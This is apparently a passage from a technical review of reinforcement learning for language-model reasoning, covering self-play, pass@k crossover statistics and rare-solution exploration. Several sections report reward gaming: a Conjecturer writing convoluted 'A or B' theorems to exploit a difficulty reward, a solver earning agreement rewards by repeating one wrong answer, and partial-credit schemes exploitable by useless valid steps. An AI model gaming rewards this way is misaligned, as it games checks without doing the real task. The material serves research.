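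A more important difference is that a beginner succeeds far more often at Go than in text. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so half of the results are successes. In text, even if a verifier checks only the last two tokens for the right answer, random tokens from that vocabulary will match it about once in 10 billion attempts. That rare success would also reward the gibberish before the answer.

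A language model therefore needs human text to get started. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The model will write that exact solution about once in 38,000 attempts, which is within reach of a large training run. But if one of the tokens begins an unusual step and has a probability of one in a million, the model will write the solution only about once in 34 billion attempts. Yue and colleagues argue that what a model learned from human text makes reward possible but also narrows its search.

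Go also gives the learner better guidance during a game. AlphaGo Zero's search compares moves at every turn, and the network learns from that comparison, whereas ordinary RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. The slides list intermediate feedback, better exploration and outside tools among the possible remedies.

In Go, a self-play opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so games stay challenging without anyone making them harder, but a fixed set of mathematics problems does not get harder as the model improves.

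Finally, a program can check a proof exactly, but not most other text. No program can reliably decide whether an essay is insightful or an economic policy is wise. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They suggest adding a second network that turns measurements from the world into a reward suited to a user's goal, and adjusts that reward according to the user's satisfaction. They sketch this idea without testing it, and it reintroduces human judgement, though in smaller amounts.

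### A language model that sets its own tasks

Some kinds of self-play can't take a language model beyond its data, even in principle. In SPIN, for example, a model trains against its own previous version. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this training provably converges to the distribution of the training data. To get further, a system needs new tasks and an outside way to check the answers.

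Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a system around short Python programs. The same language model proposes tasks and solves them. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. To propose a task of the first two kinds, the model writes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice to get the correct output and to check that the program works and gives the same result both times. Python later checks the solver's answer.

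The proposer earns the most for tasks that the solver can only just manage. If the solver's success rate on a task is s, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds on one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds on seven, and nothing if it always or never succeeds. This reward imitates how a Go opponent keeps pace with the learner. The team started the process with one trivial program, which returns its input.

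Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on mathematics and programming benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6%. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though all its training tasks involved code. Several models trained on mathematics problems scored higher, up to 45.8%. Larger models gained more from self-play, with the average rising by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The smallest model seemed to plateau on tasks like those it trained on.

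"Zero data" here means no outside tasks. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, the base model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between removing people from the training loop and removing the human knowledge that a system starts with. After Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose version of the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 46.8%, compared with 46.7% for the developer's own fine-tuned version. Matching that version without curated tasks is impressive, but it doesn't suggest abilities that ordinary training couldn't produce.

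Training the model to propose tasks also mattered less than one would expect from the design. When the team only prompted the proposer, without training it, the average score fell by just 1.4 points. The main results come from one answer per problem, with the model always choosing its most likely token, so they can't establish whether self-play enabled the model to solve new problems.

### Collapse and stalling

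In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this kind of system keep it stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs it had written, and repeated the test in a small artificial language where every valid program has exactly one answer. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave consistent output. In others, it admitted everything readable. The solver earned rewards either for correct answers or for matching its other answers to the same task.

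| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python tasks | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, the Python training pool filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous, for example because it depended on how the computer displayed decimals. A solver rewarded for agreement among its answers could also easily earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. With a partial filter, accuracy stayed at 65% when 20% of the invalid programs got through, but fell to 0.4% when 40% did.

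Even in the successful runs, with the filter on, a solver trained without feedback on whether its answers were right scored 67%, nearly as high as the 71% for one trained with it. Most of the improvement on Python tasks therefore didn't depend on correct answers from the environment. Training probably made the model more consistent at something it could already do, which looks much more like sharpening than like how AlphaGo Zero learned.

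Even the stable runs stopped improving. With correct-answer rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old tasks, and then stopped. In runs with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of new proposals ended up qualifying for training, mostly because the rest were no longer at a useful difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which would give up part of the independence from people that motivated self-play.

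### Whether self-play brings new problems within reach

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, come closest to measuring expansion. They used 3,323 mathematics problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Their system had three roles, which all started from the same 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model. For each problem still unsolved, a Conjecturer wrote a simpler, related theorem. A Solver tried to prove both the problem and the new theorem, and Lean checked its proofs. A Guide scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the Conjecturer's reward was that score multiplied by a measure of difficulty.

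The Guide was meant to stop the Conjecturer from gaming the difficulty reward. Without it, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The Solver could prove many of these theorems, but doing so did little to help it solve the original problems. Keeping the Conjecturer fixed avoided this, but the Solver soon mastered everything the Conjecturer proposed.

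The full system solved more problems than either ordinary reinforcement learning or repeated sampling without training. Based on a curve fitted to the results, its long-run share of solved problems would be 7% above that of reinforcement learning. The system also outperformed a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, but the larger model got only four attempts per problem, while the smaller one trained on the problems for about 200 rounds with eight attempts each.

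Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 problems in 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 attempts per problem. Self-play solved almost 10% of them after 8 million attempts. This comparison favors self-play, because the team picked the problems on which the other method had scored zero, and self-play had a larger budget. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have solved some of them too. Still, the advantage over repeated sampling is evidence of expansion on these problems. It isn't evidence of a broader ability, because all of them were training problems, and the count includes any problem solved even once during training.

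People also still supplied most of what the system aimed at, since the 3,323 targets came mostly from a collection of human mathematics problems. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and also cut off the Conjecturer's access to the targets, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Restoring only that access recovered most of the benefit. The fitted long-run share of solved problems was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it, and the fits can vary by about 1.1 points.

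*CompassPlay* (2026) takes the same approach further by rewarding a proposer for tasks that should improve the solver on a chosen set of reference problems. For programming, these are external problems with known solutions. Go needs no such set because learning to beat the current opponent usually makes a player better at the whole game. A language model, however, can keep improving at its own puzzles without getting closer to a proof that someone wants.

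## What tests with many samples can show

Much of the case for sharpening rests on pass@k curves that cross. The trained model leads at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it at some larger k, called the crossover. Yue and colleagues took their crossovers as evidence that training adds no new abilities. Critics reply that some of the base model's rare correct answers aren't real solutions, and that some crossovers may come from chance or the test's settings.

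### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on 64% of problems. A base model's guesses are much better than random, so luck could explain part of its success at large k.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. An output counts as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. If d of n outputs meet that standard, the estimate for one problem is

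CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula but counts every correct answer. Suppose a model writes four outputs, two with the right answer but only one of those with sound reasoning. Its pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, and its CoT-pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.50.

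There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the team used a language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. It read each solution three times, listing errors and giving a verdict each time. The team reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if the judge approved it at least once, at least twice or all three times. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

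They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement-learned version that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up as k grew. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data ended before that competition, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The lead was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training didn't improve performance.

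The base model reached some correct answers through invalid reasoning. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model declared without justification that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, and still arrived at the correct answer of 480. On a problem about a tetrahedron, it wrote down a wrong formula, claimed to have calculated the values without showing any calculation, and gave the correct answer of 104. That looks more like a remembered answer than a lucky one, since the problem is from 2024 and could have been in the training data.

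Yue and colleagues' hand checks suggest otherwise. The base model had at least one sound argument for nearly all the rarely solved problems, including five of six clear AIME cases, and for seven of the eight hardest problems with pictures that they checked. At k = 1,024, CoT-pass@k measures nearly the same thing as these checks, which is whether the model ever wrote a sound solution. Yet on the AIME, Wen's judge must have found no sound solution for some problems that the base model had answered correctly.

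Part of the disagreement may come from how strict the judges were. The 8-billion-parameter judge had instructions to count missing steps as errors, whereas Yue and colleagues set aside one AIME case as unclear because its solution skipped steps. CoT-pass@k may therefore penalise a good idea with an incomplete write-up. Repeating the judgement also reduces errors less than the team calculated. If the judge wrongly approves 10% of bad solutions, requiring three approvals cuts that to 0.1% only when its mistakes are independent, and a model that misreads an argument once will probably misread it again.

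Luck and memory seem likely to inflate base models' AIME scores at large k, but the evidence is six AIME cases on one side and a fallible judge on the other, so the size of the effect is unknown. Luck and memory can't explain every crossover, because Yue's curves also crossed in programming, where luck matters much less.

Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO favours sound reasoning even though its verifier checks only answers. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share s of the rollouts is sound, then in large groups the average advantages are

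sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ  unsound: −s(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and s = 0.2, sound rollouts get about +1.46 on average and unsound ones about −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This is equally compatible with sharpening, because there must already be sound rollouts to reward. The effect can also be slow. After 180 steps of the team's own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

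### Whether the curves really cross

The pass@k curves of a base model and its RL-trained version can cross by chance. Yang (2026) argues in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that researchers have treated visible crossings as established without the right test. The estimates of pass@50 and pass@51 reuse the same outputs and are almost perfectly correlated, so separate error bars at each k can't show that the curves cross. A test for a crossover must show both that the trained model leads at some small k and that it trails at a larger one.

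Yang therefore works with the difference

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model,

measured on the same problems. To see how much D could vary by chance, the method gives each problem a random weight, applies that weight at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times. The result is a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang counts a crossover as statistically supported only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

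Nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, went through this test at the usual limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per output. The curves for those four all visibly crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the one for Qwen2.5-7B met the standard. Its band fell below zero at k = 114, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even this result did not hold after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

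The other crossovers may still be real. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem would detect a real loss of the size observed in ProRL, the model that NVIDIA researchers trained for unusually long, only 21% of the time. A reliable test would need about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding samples per problem. In one of Yang's simulations, a test with about a million outputs detected a loss 88% of the time when the outputs were spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time when they were spread over 1,000.

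By this standard the AIME, with 30 problems, is far too small. Yue's base model solved four AIME problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four differences would be losses one time in 16. Wu and colleagues counted 175 losses and 48 gains for ProRL over more than 3,000 questions. That gap is much too large to be due to chance alone, though other things can also distort such a count.

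### Outputs that run out of room

Every test sets a maximum output length, and an output that reaches it before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models tend to ramble, so they usually lose more answers this way. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, against its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Base outputs cut off | Trained outputs cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Its lead at the largest k | Crossover |
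|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Supported |

With an 8,000-token limit, more than half of the trained model's lead on a single attempt came from the base model reaching the limit before finishing. The limit also hid a crossover, where the base model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts (k) grows. In an extreme case, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its outputs at 8,000 tokens, and its trained version stayed ahead at every k.

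A token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. With a limit of 8,000 tokens on programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model on one attempt and showed no loss that the data supported. With a limit of 2,000, reinforcement learning seemed to have made both models worse at every k up to 64, because they ran out of tokens even more often than the base model did.

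However, token limits probably don't explain the crossovers in Yue's main comparisons. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter base models used there write fairly short solutions, and in Yang's tests they hit the limit on less than 2% of outputs.

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. Each model made 128 attempts per problem, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. All four trained models had started from base models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

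| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Where the trained model first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No supported loss |

The two small models therefore cross, though their losses are much smaller than their gains on a single attempt. It is too early to conclude that larger models avoid the problem, because only two were tested, they differ from the small ones in training as well as size, and the test stops at 128 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, which used far more samples, Skywork-OR1-7B lost more questions than it gained, so its losses may appear only at larger k.

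### Equally hard problems that come apart

Yang finds that a problem's difficulty for the base model is a poor predictor of how training will affect it. This differs from the usual explanation of a crossover, that training helps with easier problems and hurts the hardest ones. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. If the success rate on the second problem had stayed at 14 in 128, the chance of 128 straight failures would have been about 1 in 2.75 million. Splitting the trained model's attempts into halves also gave consistent results, with 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and none in either half on the second.

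Such a split can produce a crossover even when the average problem gets much easier. Take two problems that the base model solves on 1% of attempts, and suppose training moves one to 20% and the other to 0.01%:

| | k = 1 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems before training | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Problem that improves | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Problem that gets worse | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Average after training | 0.10 | 0.51 |

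The average success rate on one attempt rises tenfold, while the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts falls by almost half. If training had instead moved both problems to 10%, the one-attempt average would be the same, and the model would almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. The loss comes from the spread between the problems. With 256 attempts, raising one problem's success rate from 1% to 20% adds too little to make up for the other's fall to 0%.

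To test whether this happens in practice, Yang fitted a statistical model to the results and replaced the varied outcomes of equally hard problems with their average. ProRL's crossover disappeared. DeepScaleR's only moved from k = 23 to k = 51, so the variation explains only part of that crossover. In the fitted models, training improved average performance on hard problems.

### Locked problems

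Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. On the competition set, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked problems, or 3.1% of the total. Yang reports that removing them eliminates both crossovers, but at k = 128 this is true by definition. Each model had 128 attempts, so the difference between their scores at that point is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of locked ones, divided by the total, and removing the locked ones leaves only gains. A more informative check removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, regardless of the trained model's results. Both crossovers remained, so the locked problems aren't just the hardest ones.

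The same arithmetic implies that DeepScaleR newly solved about 12 problems and ProRL about 11. So a crossover doesn't rule out expansion, because a model can newly solve some problems while losing more. The gains also don't prove that the model learned new methods, since the base model can fail 128 times on a problem it is able to solve.

Luck affects the locked problems too. The base model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these, and ProRL never solved 44%. But even if training left the success rate on a problem at 1 in 128, the model would fail all of its next 128 attempts 37% of the time, so many of these problems may not be locked. When Yang drew 4,352 samples for each of 22 problems that had seemed locked for ProRL in the 16,000-token test, the model still never solved 13 of them, which puts its success rate on each of the 13 below about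 0.07%.

On locked problems, the trained models keep giving the same wrong answer. On the competition set, the most common wrong answer made up 51–58% of outputs on these problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that weren't locked. In about half the cases, that answer was already the base model's most common wrong answer. The trained models aren't running out of tokens, since they finish their reasoning and give an answer more than 99% of the time on locked problems.

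Yang's explanation starts from a formula for the ideal result of one kind of reinforcement learning. The formula raises the probability of each output to a power, then multiplies the result by a bonus if the output is correct. Suppose the power is 2, the bonus is 5, and the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, always with the same correct solution. On the first problem, the other 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong outputs. The correct solution gets a weight of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 and the wrong outputs get a total of 90 × 0.01² = 0.009, so the success rate rises to 85%. On the second problem, a single wrong output has the whole 90%. It gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, so the success rate falls to 6%. Sharpening could therefore help with one problem and hurt another that the base model solves equally often. The formula describes problems that the model trains on, so applying it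 to new test problems takes an extra assumption.

Showing ProRL the start of a correct solution rarely helped on nine problems it still failed to solve. Yang had it continue from the openings of correct solutions written by the base model. It never succeeded with up to 128 tokens of help. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% of the time with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, by contrast, a few symbols were often enough, because the trained model had stopped using certain openings but could still complete solutions that began with them.

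One competition problem illustrates the difference. Its correct answer is 179/250, and finding it requires noticing that certain corner regions overlap. DeepScaleR or ProRL could write down that fact, then soon cast doubt on it and return to the simpler answer, 89/125, which appeared in 125 of 128 outputs. A training method that only encourages more varied openings probably wouldn't fix this.

Yang's main counts are based only on final answers, so Wen's objection still applies to them. The base model may have solved some of the locked problems once by faulty reasoning. This can't be true of all of them, since the base model produced a verified correct solution to each of the nine problems in the last test.

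### A controlled comparison up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their data, training length and starting points. Yang therefore trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems, with different group sizes or a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model, and the fifth with supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 problems in the same pool that came with written solutions. Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at each and 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

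With one attempt per problem, a GRPO version that used groups of eight scored about 23 points higher than the base model, and the fine-tuned version scored about 12 points higher. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned version never fell behind, and at 4,096 attempts it solved 24 more problems than the base model.

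The evidence for the fine-tuned model's lead is stronger than for GRPO's losses. Only the GRPO version with groups of eight had a statistically supported crossover, and at k = 4,096 the bands for all four GRPO versions include zero. The band for fine-tuning stays above zero, from 0.2 to 1.4 points. The fine-tuned model also had written solutions to learn from, as in Wu's comparison. Some of its lead could come from finishing more often than the base model within the short limit of 3,072 tokens. In another of Yang's tests, with a limit of about 3,072 tokens, the base model was cut off on 12.8% of outputs.

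The two methods also reduced the variety of answers by different amounts. In a separate test with 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the base model averaged 18.2 different answers per problem, the fine-tuned version 8.6 and the GRPO versions about 4. These training runs were very short, with 17 to 30 times fewer steps than DeepScaleR or ProRL, so they can't show what longer training would do.

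Before drawing the 4,096 samples, Yang used the results from 256 to predict them. The predictions were fairly accurate about where the GRPO crossovers would occur, but they got the order of some models wrong at k = 4,096. One GRPO version was predicted to beat the base model but fell behind it, while the fine-tuned version was predicted to fall behind the base model but beat it. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving another, it will usually solve neither in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second.

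## When reinforcement learning can find a rare solution

A test with 256 samples usually can't distinguish a problem that a model solves once in 100,000 attempts from one that it can never solve. In principle, the difference matters a great deal for training, because reinforcement learning can raise any nonzero probability, however small. A model gives almost every possible output a nonzero probability, so the practical limit is how much sampling it takes to find the solution, though sometimes a model finds it and still doesn't learn it.

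### What ideal training would do

Many training methods reward correct outputs and penalise the policy for moving away from the base model. Let q(y) be the base model's probability for output y, R(y) the reward for that output, and π the policy. The goal is then to maximise

E[R] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ q),

where the average is over outputs from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over the same outputs, and it measures how far the policy has moved. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible policy is

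π*(y) = q(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for q(y) and substitute the result into the goal. The rewards cancel, which leaves

(1/β) [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].

Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when π equals π*.

If correct outputs earn 1 and all others earn 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by e^β and then rescales. A base model with success rate p would end up, as Zhou (2026) notes in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, with a success rate of

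p′ = p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p).

Training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^β. At β = 10, this factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of one in a million to 2.2%. At β = 20, the same initial rate would rise to 99.8%. A success rate of exactly zero would stay at zero for any β.

Even ideal training multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so it doesn't make rare solutions more likely relative to common ones. If a base model proves a theorem by a standard method 10% of the time and by an original method once in a million, the standard proof will still be 100,000 times as common after training. Rewarding correctness can make an original method common only if the usual ones fail, or if the verifier also measures something the original method does better, such as speed.

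### What sampled training finds

The ideal formula includes every possible output, but real training uses only the outputs it samples. On average, a solution with probability p first appears after 1/p samples. DeepSeek sampled about 5.3 million rollouts in the whole R1-Zero run. If all of them had been attempts at a single problem with a success rate of one in a million, about five would have been correct. At a success rate of one in a billion, there would have been a 0.5% chance of getting even one correct rollout.

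A group in which every rollout fails also gives GRPO no learning signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a blind spot of such training. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Base model's success rate | After ideal training (β = 10) | Average samples per success | Groups of 16 with no success |
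|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 10 | 18.5% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 100 | 85.1% |
| 0.1% | 95.7% | 1,000 | 98.4% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 1 million | 99.998% |

If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, ideal training would make it reliable, but 98% of real groups provide no learning signal about the problem because all 16 rollouts fail. When one rollout in a group succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and each failure gets −0.26.

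*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that the chance of a group of G rollouts containing a given kind of solution is at most G times that solution's probability, so larger groups help at most in proportion to their size. The paper also points out that the limit can be absolute when training samples with a top-p cut-off. A token with a probability of one in a million will nearly always fall below the cut-off, and then no number of rollouts will include it. Developers can change this setting, however.

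These calculations treat p as fixed, but the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on other problems changes p. Suppose training attempts a problem 160 times in total. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 15%. If practice on related problems raises the rate to 1%, the chance rises to 80%, and if training lowers the rate to 0.01%, it falls to 1.6%.

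Zhou thinks the rate often falls. Updates from easier problems can make the model more confident in general, including in its usual wrong answer to this problem, even though a group of failures doesn't directly reward that answer. The rare solution may then disappear before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. This is plausible, but Zhou compares models before and after training and doesn't follow individual solutions during it. The rate can also rise. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, practice on short problems taught a model shortcuts that let it solve much longer problems.

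### Rewards for partial progress

A graded reward can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a solution. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the verifier checks only the whole solution, the model will need 100,000 attempts, on average, to get its first success.

If the verifier can reward each step, the model needs about ten attempts to get the first step right. If training then makes that step reliable, the second takes about ten more, and all five steps take about 50. This assumes that one success is enough to master a step. But even if each step takes 100 successes, the total is about 5,000 samples, a twentieth of the number needed to find one complete solution without partial credit. For a ten-step solution, the same calculation gives about 10,000 samples with partial credit, compared with 10 billion without it.

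DELTA's puzzle-solving model needed partial credit of this kind before it could learn from a pass/fail reward. But for many important problems, nobody knows how to assign partial credit. A proof checker can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, but not that the line brings the proof closer to the theorem. A model rewarded for each valid line could keep collecting rewards by writing true statements that don't help prove the theorem.

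Partial credit can also lead a model away from the solution. For example, suppose a program must decide whether a number is prime, and the tests are random numbers below a million. A program that always answers "no" passes about 92% of them, because only about 8% of those numbers are prime. An unfinished attempt at a real primality test might pass far fewer, so training would favour the program that always answers "no".

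Some methods compute a graded reward by measuring how much a piece of reasoning raises the model's own probability of writing the correct answer. Guided-RLVR includes a bonus of this type, though for mathematics it gives the bonus only to rollouts that were already correct. Computing this kind of reward requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used on open problems.

### What theory says about coverage

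Coverage is a measure of how well the base model's outputs include good ones. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse its role in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They assume a simplified "linear softmax" policy, which scores each output by a weighted sum of fixed features, and a learner that can use the base model only by sampling from it. They measure coverage with the average of

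π*(y) / q(y)

over outputs from a near-optimal policy π*. A high value means poor coverage. If π* always writes one particular solution and the base model writes it with probability p, the value is 1/p.

Their main result is that, in the worst case, the running time of any algorithm of this kind must grow with that value. The number of rewards it needs can be much smaller, so a learner might need a verifier to score only a few outputs but still have to generate a vast number to find the ones worth scoring. They also give an algorithm that is efficient whenever coverage is good, so in this setting good coverage is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

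Under further assumptions, they show that a learner that explores step by step can depend on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole outputs. This resembles the benefit of partial credit, where the number of attempts needed depended on the 0.1 chance of each step and not on the 0.00001 chance of all five.

The bound supports the view that the base model matters, but it doesn't give a number for any real model. It describes the worst case, in which nothing learned from easier problems helps with the hard one. The analysis also keeps the network's internal features fixed, whereas real networks change theirs during training. The bound doesn't apply to a learner that gets information from sources other than the base model's samples.

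### Remedies that use only the model's own outputs

An exploration bonus rewards variety, so it adds information only about what the model has already tried or how uncertain it is. Yang and colleagues compared two such bonuses with plain GRPO on 500 competition problems. One rewarded uncertainty about the next token, and the other variety in the model's internal representations. With either bonus, the trained model's solutions varied less than with plain GRPO, both in wording and in equations. The team was promoting a rival method, but the result fits the earlier evidence that more randomness in tokens doesn't have to mean more variety in approach.

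Zhou got a somewhat better result from an entropy bonus. In a single run, the bonus raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 68.4% to 70.8% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 25.0% to 22.9%.

Another option is to train directly for pass@k. Its slope as p rises, which determines how hard training pushes on a problem, is

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 16, the slope is 15.8 at p = 0.001 and only 0.0005 at p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and has little effect on the rest. But training still has to estimate the slope from samples, and if they all fail, there is no correct output to make more likely.

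Other methods try to protect rare successes in nearly opposite ways. One of them, *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), gives rarer correct answers a larger reward, as GRPO does, but limits the size of that reward and adds a fixed penalty to every failure. A group of attempts with no successes therefore still changes the model, but only by steering it away from what it has tried. Xu and colleagues report gains in accuracy and pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks. They accept that a model with almost no chance of success needs an outside signal.

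Before training on a problem, Zhou's method draws eight samples from the original base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, the method drops the reward and only penalises the model for drifting from the base model on that problem. When the base model's success rate on a problem is 1%, all eight samples are wrong 92% of the time, so the method mostly preserves rare solutions rather than making them more common.

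Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with each method, for 1,000 updates. On olympiad-level test problems, single-attempt accuracy averaged 25.1% with GRPO and 29.0% with the protective method. Within 256 attempts, the GRPO models solved 68.3% of the problems, the models trained with the protective method solved 73.0%, and the base model solved 69.1%. The gains were similar in all three runs.

A separate set of 3,000 problems was meant to show where the difference came from. Among "boundary" problems, which the base model solved on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts, the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve an average of 654, compared with 91 for the protective method. These figures need some caution because Zhou also lists only 201 losses for GRPO across all problems. Both counts can be right only if they come from different problem sets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

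One of Zhou's control runs left out the problems that failed the check, about 70% of the training set, and still beat plain GRPO, scoring 26.7% on one attempt and 70.5% within 256 attempts. If this single run is representative, the model learned little of general use under GRPO from problems it rarely solved, and training on them may even have done harm.

### Remedies that bring in outside information

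If the model's own samples don't contain a solution, something else has to make one more likely. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with very short hints. For each training problem, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, suggests two techniques, such as "generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem". The small model doesn't have to solve the problem, and nobody checks its suggestions. About half the rollouts receive one hint. Training also teaches the model to write the successful solutions without the hint.

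A hint can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a model chooses the right technique once in 10,000 attempts, and succeeds in one of every 100 attempts that use it. Without a hint, it solves the problem once in a million attempts. With a hint that names the technique, it solves the problem about once in 100.

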